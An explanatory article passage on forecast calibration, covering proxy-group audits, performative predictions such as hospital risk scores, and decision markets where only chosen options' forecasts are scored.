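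An analyst can keep the gain in accuracy and correct the calibration afterwards. Gneiting and Ranjan study a method that passes the average through an adjustable curve, the cumulative beta distribution. When both of its parameters are 2, the curve lowers 25% to 16%, raises 75% to 84% and leaves 50% unchanged. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) compare this method with other ways to forecast the first hard freeze of the season in Norway and parts of Fennoscandia. They estimate its parameters from past forecasts and outcomes.

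The same approach works for composites. An analyst could replace the northern composites of 10% and 40% with 2% and 48% for future bills, provided the relationship between votes and support stays the same. But a correction fitted to limited data can make forecasts worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged two credit risk models, then recalibrated the average. On test data, recalibration raised the log loss, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, from 0.52 to 0.75.

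### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities built from conditional judgments were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

One possible reason is that random errors in the parts partly cancel. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error of such estimates from the characteristics of their components. Suppose there are two contexts, and that r, q₁ and q₀ each have an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If their true values are 50%, 60% and 40%, the composite's error has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. If they are 50%, 90% and 10%, it is about 11 points,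 because an error in r matters more when q₁ and q₀ are further apart. If a direct judgment's error has the same 10-point standard deviation, splitting the question reduces random error in the first case but not in the second.

Splitting a question may also reduce accuracy if the separate judgments are more complex or less familiar than the original, or if making so many of them causes fatigue, according to a passage quoted in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. Even if a composite forecast is more consistent and has a better average score, it may not be calibrated.

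### When the context is guessed

Sometimes the context already exists but the analyst can't observe it. For example, US lenders often do not record a borrower's race, so regulators estimate it from surname and address. The estimated race is itself a context, so forecasts calibrated within each estimated group are calibrated overall, but they may not be calibrated within the true groups.

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 members, with event rates of 20% and 60%. An analyst guesses membership correctly 80% of the time in each group, and the guess gives no further information about the event once we know the true group.

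| Guessed group | True group | Cases | Events | Share with event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 400 | 80 | 20% | 28% |
| A | B | 100 | 60 | 60% | 28% |
| B | A | 100 | 20 | 20% | 52% |
| B | B | 400 | 240 | 60% | 52% |

The event happened in 140 of the 500 cases guessed to be in A, or 28%, and in 260 of the 500 guessed to be in B, or 52%. The forecasts are therefore calibrated in each guessed group and overall. But they average 32.8% for cases truly in A, where the event rate is 20%, and 47.2% for cases truly in B, where it is 60%.

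The 28% forecast is a weighted average, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%. It meets the joint condition, so it is calibrated overall. But a forecaster who has only the guess cannot be calibrated in both true groups, because no single number can match both 20% and 60%.

### Estimating differences between groups from guesses

Auditors face a related problem when they use guessed groups to measure how much event rates differ between the true groups. Here the true groups differ by 40 points, but the guessed groups differ by only 24. *ℓBISG* (2026), on predicting race and ethnicity from names, explains that if people are assigned to their most likely group, the resulting estimate is of the rate in the guessed group, not the true one, and derives the bias this causes.

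Drawing each person's group at random from the probabilities can make the bias worse, even though it seems more cautious. If the auditor randomly assigns 20% of the cases guessed to be in A to group B, and 20% of those guessed to be in B to group A, the estimated rates are on average 32.8% for A and 47.2% for B, a gap of only 14.4 points. The random draws ignore the outcome, which is evidence about the group. Among cases guessed to be in A, the true chance of being in B is 60/140, or 43%, if the event happened, but only 40/360, or 11%, if it did not.

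Drawing groups from probabilities that account for the outcome removes the bias. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) proves that if the probabilities are calibrated given the outcome, the drawn groups have the same joint distribution with the outcome as the true groups do. In the example, drawing groups using 43% and 11%, and the corresponding figures for cases guessed to be in B, gives average event rates of 20% and 60%.

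Repeating the draws does not reveal errors in the probabilities. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) drew each voter's race 500 times from a classifier's probabilities to estimate racial gaps among voters in two states. The standard errors were under 2 points, but the estimates missed the true gaps by an average of 6.6 points for geographic outcomes and 24.5 points for party registration. The paper also warns that a low calibration error does not ensure unbiased estimates of such gaps.

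*Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows how to estimate the gap directly from the probabilities. When there are no other variables to adjust for, the estimate is the covariance of p and Y divided by the variance of p, where p is now the probability of belonging to group B. In the example, p is 20% or 80%, the covariance is 0.036 and the variance is 0.09, so the estimate is 0.40. This equals the true gap of 40 points, even though the auditor never sees anyone's true group.

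The method relies on two assumptions. First, p must be calibrated given itself and any variables the audit adjusts for. A neighbourhood's average generally fails this condition if the audit adjusts for personal characteristics that also predict membership. Kurbucz recommends testing the assumption on a sample with known groups. If p could be off by up to 5 points, the estimated gap of 40 points could be off by up to 11 points under Kurbucz's general bound.

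The second assumption is that p gives no further information about the average outcome once we know the true group and those variables. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) shows this failing in an audit of incomes that used census records of 30,162 people and treated race as unobserved. The race probabilities passed the calibration checks, but the model that produced them used occupation and other features related to income. A separate check pointed to a direct link between these features and income as the source of the problem.

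Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) prove in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* that a forecaster's calibration error in a true group is at most its error in the guessed group plus either the rate of wrong guesses or the square root of the product of that rate and the Brier score, whichever is smaller. They weight each error by the group's share of all cases. Measured this way, the error for group A in the example is 0.064 and the bound is 0.20, so the bound is correct but loose.

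In one of the paper's experiments, a model looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays without access to the patients' recorded sex or race. Recalibrating it on guessed groups cut the worst bound on a group's weighted error from about 0.42 to 0.13. However, a bound of 0.13 is uninformative for a group that makes up less than 13% of the cases. Each group's error is weighted by its share of the cases, so that group's weighted error would be below 0.13 even if every forecast for it were completely wrong.

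### Testing a set of paired forecasts

For questions with two possible contexts, an analyst needs five numbers for each pair: r, q₁, q₀, the context Z and the outcome Y. The three forecasts should date from the same moment, before anyone knew the context. The test then has four steps:

1. Calculate the composite for every pair, including those where the less likely context occurred.
2. Group the pairs into bins by composite, and compare the average composite in each bin with the frequency of the event.
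3. In each bin, average Y − q_Z and (Z − r) × (q₁ − q₀) separately. The two averages add up to the bin's total error.
4. Check r separately at different values of q₁ and q₀, and check each conditional forecast separately at different values of r and the other conditional forecast. With too few pairs for separate bins, regress Z − r on all three forecasts, and do the same for Y − q_Z within each context. Any clear pattern is evidence against the joint condition.

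Applied to the two legislatures, the third step shows which analyst's forecasts need correcting.

| Legislature | Composite | Share passed | Total error (points) | From passage forecasts | From vote forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 10% | 2% | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Northern | 40% | 48% | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Southern | 10% | 4% | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Southern | 40% | 64% | +24 | 0 | +24 |

The fourth step can reveal a problem sooner than the second. With 200 northern bills in the same proportions, 100 would have a composite of 10%, and 2 of those would pass instead of the expected 10, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. Only 20 of those 100 bills would get a vote, and 2 would pass instead of the 10 implied by the 50% forecast, a gap of 3.6 standard errors.

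Conditional forecasts for unlikely contexts are rarely tested, but they have little effect on the composite. A context with a 2% chance of occurring would appear in about 20 of 1,000 pairs, and a 30-point error in its conditional forecast would change the composite by 0.6 points.

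## When the forecast changes which context occurs

The analysts who forecast votes on bills had no influence on the legislature, but other forecasts influence the events they describe. If a hospital publishes a high risk of complications, doctors may treat more patients and so prevent some of the complications. A forecast that affects its own outcome is called performative. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the word to the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" performs an act instead of describing one. One of their examples is a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route stops being the fastest.

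In the simplest case, the forecast affects the outcome only by changing which context occurs. Suppose the event rate in each context, q_z, is fixed, but the chance of each context depends on the published overall forecast p. Let r_z(p) be the chance of context z once p is public. The forecast is calibrated only if

p = Σ r_z(p) × q_z.

This is the formula for a composite forecast, except that p now appears on both sides. The forecaster needs a number that is still right after people react to it.

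### A hospital that publishes its overall risk

Suppose the risk of a complication is 50% for untreated patients and 10% for treated ones. Doctors have been treating 25% of patients, so the overall risk is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%, and the hospital publishes that figure. Doctors then start treating a share of patients equal to the published risk, so they treat 400 of the next 1,000. Complications occur in 40 of the treated patients and 300 of the 600 untreated ones, so the overall risk is now 34%.

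The law of total expectation holds in both periods, and the conditional forecasts of 10% and 50% were right in both, but the weights changed. A change in the mix of contexts doesn't affect overall calibration when the same forecast is calibrated in every context, but the 40% forecast was wrong for both treated and untreated patients.

The hospital could publish the new figure and keep updating it.

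| Round | Published risk | Share treated | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 34% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 35.8% |

When the published risk is p, the actual risk is 0.5 − 0.4p. The two are equal when p = 0.5/1.4, or about 35.7%. Repeated updates converge to this value because raising the published risk by one percentage point lowers the actual risk by only 0.4 points. Each update therefore leaves an error 0.4 times the size of the previous one, with the opposite sign.

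Updating can fail if doctors react more strongly. Suppose they treat nobody when the published risk is 20% or less, and an extra 3% of patients for each point above that. Each point above 20% then lowers the actual risk by 1.2 points. A forecast of about 33.6% would be correct, but a hospital that starts at 40% moves away from it. It publishes 26%, 42.8%, 22.6% and 46.8%, and ends up alternating between 14% and 50%. In this example, the hospital can reach the correct forecast by moving only halfway to the latest observed risk each time, publishing 40%, 33%, 33.7% and then 33.6%.

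A calibrated forecast may not have the best accuracy score. With the milder response, publishing 35.7% gives a Brier score of 0.2296. Publishing 38.9% gives a slightly better score of 0.2278, although only 34.4% of patients then have complications. The higher figure leads doctors to treat more patients, which makes complications rarer and easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the error in the forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, as 35.7% is here. They call it performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it produces, as is true of 38.9%.

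### When a correct overall forecast exists

In both versions of the hospital example, the actual risk changes continuously with the published risk, so a correct forecast must exist. If the hospital publishes 0%, the actual risk can't be lower, and if it publishes 100%, the actual risk can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal at some published risk from 0% to 100%.

Economists debated this question long before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that correct public forecasts exist. Their proofs used fixed-point theorems, which generalise the argument above, but did not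 show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

If people's behaviour switches suddenly in response to a forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 epidemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50%. There are few cases with distancing and many without it, so a forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many.

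| Published probability of many cases | Distancing | Actual probability of many cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | No | 100% |
| Above 50% | Yes | 0% |

No published number can match the result. But the conditional forecasts are a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. If policymakers see both and choose the lower-risk option, both forecasts remain correct.

A correct forecast can exist despite a sudden switch. If the hospital's doctors treated everyone when the published risk was above 60% and no one otherwise, a forecast of 50% would be correct, because nobody would be treated.

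Several different forecasts can also be correct, some with much worse consequences than others. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule under which doctors do not offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a forecast survival probability below 10%. Suppose 30% of a group of patients would survive with ECMO and 5% without it. If the forecast is 5%, doctors withhold ECMO and 5% survive, but if the forecast is 30%, doctors offer it and 30% survive. Both forecasts are calibrated, so a hospital that starts with the 5% forecast would see no reason to change it.

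Perdomo proves that calibrated performative forecasts can have the worst possible accuracy. In an extreme case, an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster publishes. Every forecast is then calibrated, but publishing 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, the worst available, while publishing 0% or 100% gives a perfect score.

### When conditional forecasts stay correct

The conditional forecasts for the hospital and the epidemic stayed correct because the published forecast changed which context occurred but not the event rate within it. Boeken and colleagues show how general this is. They represent a situation by a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. For a given graph, they prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist, however people react, exactly when the context separates the forecast from the outcome.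 This means that once we know the context, the published forecast makes no difference to the probability of the event:

P(Y = 1 | Z = z, forecast published) = P(Y = 1 | Z = z).

If the context separates the forecast from the outcome, the event rates in each context do not depend on what the forecaster publishes, so the forecaster can publish those rates. If the forecast can affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the context, the outcome can react in a way that makes every forecast fail. In the example Boeken and colleagues construct, the outcome follows a particular distribution only if none of the conditional forecasts names that distribution.

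The guarantee covers every reaction the graph allows. Without separation, a correct conditional forecast may still exist for some reactions, but the graph alone does not guarantee it.

The basic theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the context and the outcome. In medicine, severity of illness often does. Suppose severe and mild patients are equally common, with these risks:

| Patients | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated |
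|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% |
| Mild | 20% | 10% |

Doctors at first treat a random half of the patients, then switch to treating only the severe ones.

| Who gets treatment | Risk among the treated | Risk among the untreated | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Severe patients only | 40% | 20% | 30% |

The conditional forecasts of 25% and 50% were correct at first. If publishing them prompted the switch, both became wrong, even though the treatment works as before. Half the patients still get treatment, so a composite forecast would weight them correctly but still give 37.5% instead of 30%. After the switch, treated patients have twice the risk of untreated ones, which makes the treatment look harmful even though it halves every patient's risk.

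If the doctors treated only severe patients from then on, the hospital could publish 40% and 20% and be correct. But suppose they do so only when the published risk for treated patients is below 30%, and otherwise treat a random half. Publishing a risk below 30% then leads to an actual risk of 40%, and publishing 30% or more leads to an actual risk of 25%, so no conditional forecast based on treatment alone can be correct.

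Forecasting separately for severe and mild patients fixes the problem, because the four risks in the first table stay the same whoever gets treatment. Boeken and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case. It requires that the context and the patient's recorded characteristics together separate the forecasting model from the outcome. The problem can recur if doctors also choose patients by something that affects the risk but is missing from the records.

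In lending, a forecast can affect the outcome in more than one way. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss an example in which a bank charges higher interest to customers with a high forecast risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Forecasting separately for each interest rate could solve this problem. But customers may also change their payment patterns to improve their forecasts. This weakens the link between those patterns and default, and knowing the interest rate does not correct for it.

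### Calibration before and after deployment

Developers often test a medical model on past patients, and sometimes test it again after doctors have begun to use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, if the model is well calibrated both times, using it made no difference to patients' outcomes. Good calibration in both tests therefore doesn't show that the model works well in practice.

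They consider patients who differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows quickly. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, so care changes for exactly one of the two groups. The proportions of the two groups stay the same. A model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated if and only if the treatment has no effect on the average outcome in the group whose care changed.

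The 2023 preprint of the same paper gives the full proof. The threshold separates the two groups, so each forecast value applies to only one group. If the forecasts are calibrated both beforehand and afterwards, each group's forecast equals both the group's old event rate and its new one, so the two rates are equal. The difference between these rates is the change in treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect, so one of these factors must be zero.

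With more than two groups, several can share a forecast, and changes in their outcomes can cancel out. Suppose two equally large groups both have a forecast and an actual risk of 30%. Doctors start treating both groups, and the risk falls to 20% in one and rises to 40% in the other. The forecast is still calibrated overall, although the treatment helped one group and harmed the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complex features and treatment policies to future work.

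A weaker result holds for any number of groups. When a model is calibrated, its average forecast equals the overall event rate. If the model and the mix of patients stay the same after deployment, so does the average forecast. Calibration both before and after deployment therefore means that the overall event rate has not changed, so this calibration cannot be evidence that the model improved outcomes on average.

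Calibration can get worse after deployment whether the forecast does good or harm. In the first hospital example, the published risk of 40% was too high because treatment prevented complications. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a harmful case, in which a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best forecast survival. The figures below are invented and assume equal numbers of slow-growing and fast-growing tumours.

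| Tumour | Forecast survival | Survival when everyone got radiotherapy | Treatment after deployment | Survival after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | Radiotherapy | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | None | 20% |

Radiotherapy made no difference to patients with slow-growing tumours, and the hospital withdrew it from the patients it did help. A calibration check would show that the 40% forecast was now too high. But the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients (0.5 is no better than chance), would improve from 0.60 to 0.71, because the difference in survival between the groups had grown.

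Researchers have to compare outcomes to find out whether a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others do not. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is less reliable because other policies may have changed at the same time or outcomes may already have been improving.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem concerns forecasts that do not specify a treatment. Forecasts for each treatment can stay calibrated while outcomes improve, as the hospital's forecasts of 10% and 50% did when the overall risk fell from 40% to 34%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using models that make such forecasts, called prediction-under-intervention models, to guide treatment. To build them, developers need either large, high-quality randomised trials or records that include every factor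 affecting both treatment and outcome.

### Remedies and their limits

**Repeated refitting** requires no knowledge of how people will react. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* gives an example from medicine.

In that 2022 paper, researchers applied a running test for loss of calibration to a calculator that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The test raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic when they left the calculator unchanged, but a continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated.

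Refitting has the same weaknesses as the hospital's updates. It may never settle if people react strongly, and it can settle on a harmful forecast, as in the ECMO example. When people act on the forecasts, it is also harder to tell whether a model is getting worse. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers forecasts of hospital readmission. If clinicians trust these forecasts, patients with a high forecast risk get more follow-up, so a low readmission rate among them may reflect good care rather than a bad forecast. Analysts can adjust for this with causal inference methods.

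**Randomised forecasts** can pass many calibration tests even when people's behaviour switches suddenly. Perdomo starts from methods that forecast one case at a time. These methods work against an adversary, so they also work when the public reacts to forecasts. The forecaster runs such a method on n real cases and saves the rule it used for each one, then picks one of the saved rules at random for every later case. For a fixed list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The result assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the features they are based on.

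In the epidemic example, a forecaster could publish 49.9% half the time and 50.1% the other half. Many cases would follow half of the forecasts, so the forecasts would look calibrated in any bin containing both values. But many cases would always follow a forecast of 49.9% and never follow one of 50.1%. Anyone who separated the two values would see that both were wrong, and neither would be useful for planning.

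*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) shows that average balance within many groups extends efficiently to performative forecasts. It also shows that direct extensions of multicalibration, a stronger guarantee, become exponentially more complex as the number of possible predictions grows.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes meant to include the true one with a stated frequency. They want this frequency to be right once the predictor has become stable. Their results depend on L, a bound on how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee the stated frequency in every such environment without sometimes listing every possible outcome. If L is below 1, the data needed grows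 by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm from decisions instead of calibrating probabilities. In its credit example, a lender could start with a threshold so strict that nobody gets a loan, then relax it in steps. At each step, the lender estimates the average loss under a looser threshold and adds one margin for sampling error and another for borrowers' reactions. The lender stops before this total exceeds a chosen limit. The second margin depends on how strongly borrowers can react, which the lender usually has to estimate from knowledge of the market.

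Forecasting by context avoids the need to predict reactions to the forecast, provided that the contexts separate the forecast from the outcome. Climate scientists do this when they forecast global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. Boeken and colleagues prove that if separation holds and every context can still occur after any forecast, refitting the conditional forecasts does not change them, so fitting them once is enough. The result assumes that the model can represent the true event rates and that there is enough data to estimate them.

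The hospital could therefore publish its risks of 10% and 50% and leave them unchanged as doctors treated more patients. If it also needed an overall figure for planning, it could estimate the share of patients doctors would treat after seeing those risks, combine the two risks using that share, and keep the result private so that nobody reacted to it.

Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that separation may be hard to justify. When it is in doubt, forecasters can sometimes predict only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used short horizons because new public health measures were unlikely to have much effect in that time. This avoids the problem only if the horizon is shorter than the time people's reactions take to affect the outcome.

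## When only the forecasts for the chosen option are ever checked

The hospital could check both of its conditional forecasts, 10% for treated patients and 50% for untreated ones, because doctors treated some patients and not others. If they had treated everyone, nobody would have learned whether the 50% was right. The same problem arises whenever people use conditional forecasts to choose between options, because they see the result of only the option they choose.

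### Voided forecasts

As with the questions about Bing and Alphabet, Metaculus scores only the conditional forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other.

A decision market applies the same rule to bets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999. Traders bet on the outcome under each option, the decision-maker chooses after seeing the prices, and traders get their money back on the options not taken. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) describes a contract that pays $1 if a candidate named Platner drops out and the Democrats win the election, and is refunded if he stays in. A second contract covers the case where he stays. Because of the refund, traders can price the first contract without judging how likely he is to drop out.

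Nobody ever checks the price for the option not taken, and even a correct conditional probability may not show what taking an option would cause. The post nevertheless describes the resulting conditional probabilities as exactly what a decision-maker needs.

### A perfect record that hides a large error

Suppose a forecaster advises on 1,000 similar decisions, each time giving option A a 60% chance of success and option B a 10% chance. The figure for A is right, but B would succeed 90% of the time. The decision-maker always picks A and succeeds 600 times, so the scored forecasts are calibrated.

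The guarantee from earlier sections holds here, but it covers only the scored forecasts. If the context is the option taken, A has all the weight and B has none, so the 80-point error for B adds nothing to the overall error. An error about an option that is never taken can still lead to a bad choice. Here, picking B every time would have produced 900 successes.

Errors of this kind are usually underestimates. If the forecaster had overrated B, the decision-maker would have picked it and soon noticed the failures.

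Boeken and colleagues call conditional forecasts observationally correct if they are right for every option that people might take after seeing them, and counterfactually correct if they are right for every option that people certainly won't take. The forecasts for A and B are observationally correct but counterfactually incorrect.

If the decision-maker instead picks B at random in 5% of the decisions, B will be tried about 50 times. It will succeed in about 45 of those trials, compared with the 5 that the forecast implied. Smaller errors take longer to detect. If B's true success rate were 20% instead of the forecast 10%, the decision-maker would need about 85 trials, or 1,700 decisions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

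### Why a forecaster might misreport

The forecaster in this example made an honest mistake, but voiding can also reward dishonesty. In another example, which Boeken and colleagues adapt from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25, because the decision-maker picks the 50% option. If the forecaster lowers the forecast for that option to 20%, the decision-maker picks the other one, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false forecast is voided because its option wasn't chosen, and the decision-maker succeeds half as often as with honest forecasts.

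Traders in a decision market have a different reason to mislead, because they earn money by correcting prices. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance, while a trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader only corrects A's price, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader profits from the correction.

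Othman and Sandholm proved that if the forecasts determine the choice, with no randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give A a 60% chance of success, but one gives B a 10% chance and the other gives it 20%. The decision-maker will pick A after either report, and the forecasters agree about A, so they also agree on the expected score of each report. For honesty to be strictly better for both of them, each report would need a higher expected score than the other, which is impossible.

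### Random choice and weighted scores

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to restore the incentive for honesty. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of selection, then divides the score for the selected option by that chance. If d_a is the chance of option a and S_a is the expected score of its forecast, the expected total is

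Σ d_a × (S_a / d_a) = Σ S_a.

The chances cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by reporting every probability honestly.

The next table applies this to the options with success rates of 50% and 25%. Lower scores are better. In the second and third rows, the decision-maker picks the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, so the weights are 1/0.95 (about 1.05) and 1/0.05 (20).

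| Method | Honest forecasts (50% and 25%) | False forecast for the first option (20% and 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the higher forecast, ordinary Brier score | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Pick it 95% of the time, ordinary Brier score | 0.247 | 0.195 |
| Pick it 95% of the time, weighted Brier score | 0.438 | 0.528 |

Random choice alone still rewards the false forecast, because the decision-maker rarely tests it. With the weights, the forecaster does better by being honest.

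Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

For markets, Chen and colleagues prove that giving traders an incentive to forecast honestly requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, and that this condition is also sufficient. The decision-maker can wait to see the final forecasts before setting the chances, as long as none is zero. The result assumes that forecasters care only about the score for each forecast, so someone who trades repeatedly may still gain by misleading others and correcting the price later. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), random choice also cannot serve as a remedy when a forecaster has an intrinsic stake in the decision.

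### What random choice costs

If the forecasts of 60% for A and 10% for B were both right, picking B in 50 of the 1,000 decisions would produce about 5 successes instead of about 30. The decision-maker would lose about 25 successes to confirm that B was worse. Chen and colleagues add that forecasters may not believe a decision-maker who promises to occasionally take a bad option.

A smaller chance reduces this loss but increases the weight. If the decision-maker picked B only 0.1% of the time, the expected loss would be half a success, but any score for B would be multiplied by 1,000. The average payment to forecasters would stay the same, while the largest possible payment would grow without limit as the chance approached zero. For example, with a budget of $5,000 and unweighted payments of up to $50, a chance below 1% could lead to a payment larger than the budget.

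*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding these drawbacks by asking experts to forecast a proxy for each option's consequences that people can observe whichever option is chosen. The decision-maker can then score every forecast and always pick the best option. The quality of the decision depends on how closely the proxy tracks the real outcome.

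Random choice may also be unnecessary if forecasters report simultaneously. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, each forecaster is uncertain enough about the others' reports to think any option could be chosen, so the reports alone can determine the choice.

If the decision-maker needs only good advice, Chen and colleagues suggest paying one expert a share of the profit for a recommendation, which gives the expert a reason to recommend the best option. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accurately forecasting the outcome of the recommended option. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two options, or the expert might recommend a worse but more predictable one. Neither method reveals whether the forecasts for the rejected options were right.

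### Correct forecasts that misstate causes

Even if each option comes up often and every conditional forecast is calibrated, the forecasts can mislead a decision-maker. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagined a US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in which voters wanted to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea. A rebellion might overthrow Kim Jong-Un, which would remove the danger. The example has seven equally likely states of the world:

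| Kim | Election winner | States | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

By assumption, the winner has no effect on whether an attack happens. If someone could make either candidate president, the risk would be 2/7, or 29%, in both cases. But an attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the correct conditional forecasts are 33% for Clinton and 25% for Bush. A voter who mistook these for the effects of electing each candidate would prefer Bush for no good reason.

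No calibration check would reveal the mistake, because the conditional forecasts match the frequencies and so does the composite, 3/7 × 1/3 + 4/7 × 1/4 = 2/7. Whoever wins, the risk is 1/2 if Kim stays and zero if he goes. The forecast is 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush only because Kim stays in two thirds of the states where Clinton wins but half of those where Bush wins. To compare the effects of electing each candidate, we have to use the same probability that Kim stays for both. He stays in 4/7 of all the states, so the risk is 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7 for each candidate.

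In its advice on choosing conditional pairs, Metaculus notes that one event may cause the other or that a single factor may drive both. It also hopes the pairs will help people understand the impact of policy decisions, but to do that, people need to know which of these is true.

Anders_H considered running separate markets for each possible state of the hidden factor, much as the hospital made separate forecasts for severe and mild patients. This becomes impractical with many factors. Ten yes-or-no factors would need 1,024 markets for each candidate, and traders might disagree about which factors mattered. The alternative was to commit in advance to choosing the president from the market prices alone, and to refund bets on the candidate who wasn't chosen.

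### The dispute over decision markets

In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that prices can mislead even when they alone determine the choice. The example, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before the market closes, traders learn which kind of coin B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

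Before the announcement, a contract on B is worth nearly $1. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip the coin and the contract will pay out, but if B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market, traders bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

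We can see what went wrong by imagining 1,000 repetitions in which traders always respond correctly to the announcement.

| Rule | Flips of A | Flips of B | Total heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flip A | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Always flip B | 0 | 1,000 | 590 |
| Wait for the announcement, then flip the better coin | 410 | 590 | 836 |

Under the third rule, B lands heads on all 590 of its flips, so an early price of $1 is a calibrated forecast for the cases where the organiser flips B. But anyone who flipped B immediately because of that price would be following the second rule, under which B lands heads only 59% of the time, so the price would not be calibrated for their flips.

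Hanson agrees that the early price is biased but calls this a minor flaw. The bias arises only when traders set prices, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. Hanson had discussed the problem since 1999. He recommended letting people with inside information trade and announcing the time of a decision just before making it. The coin market's prices were right by the time it closed.

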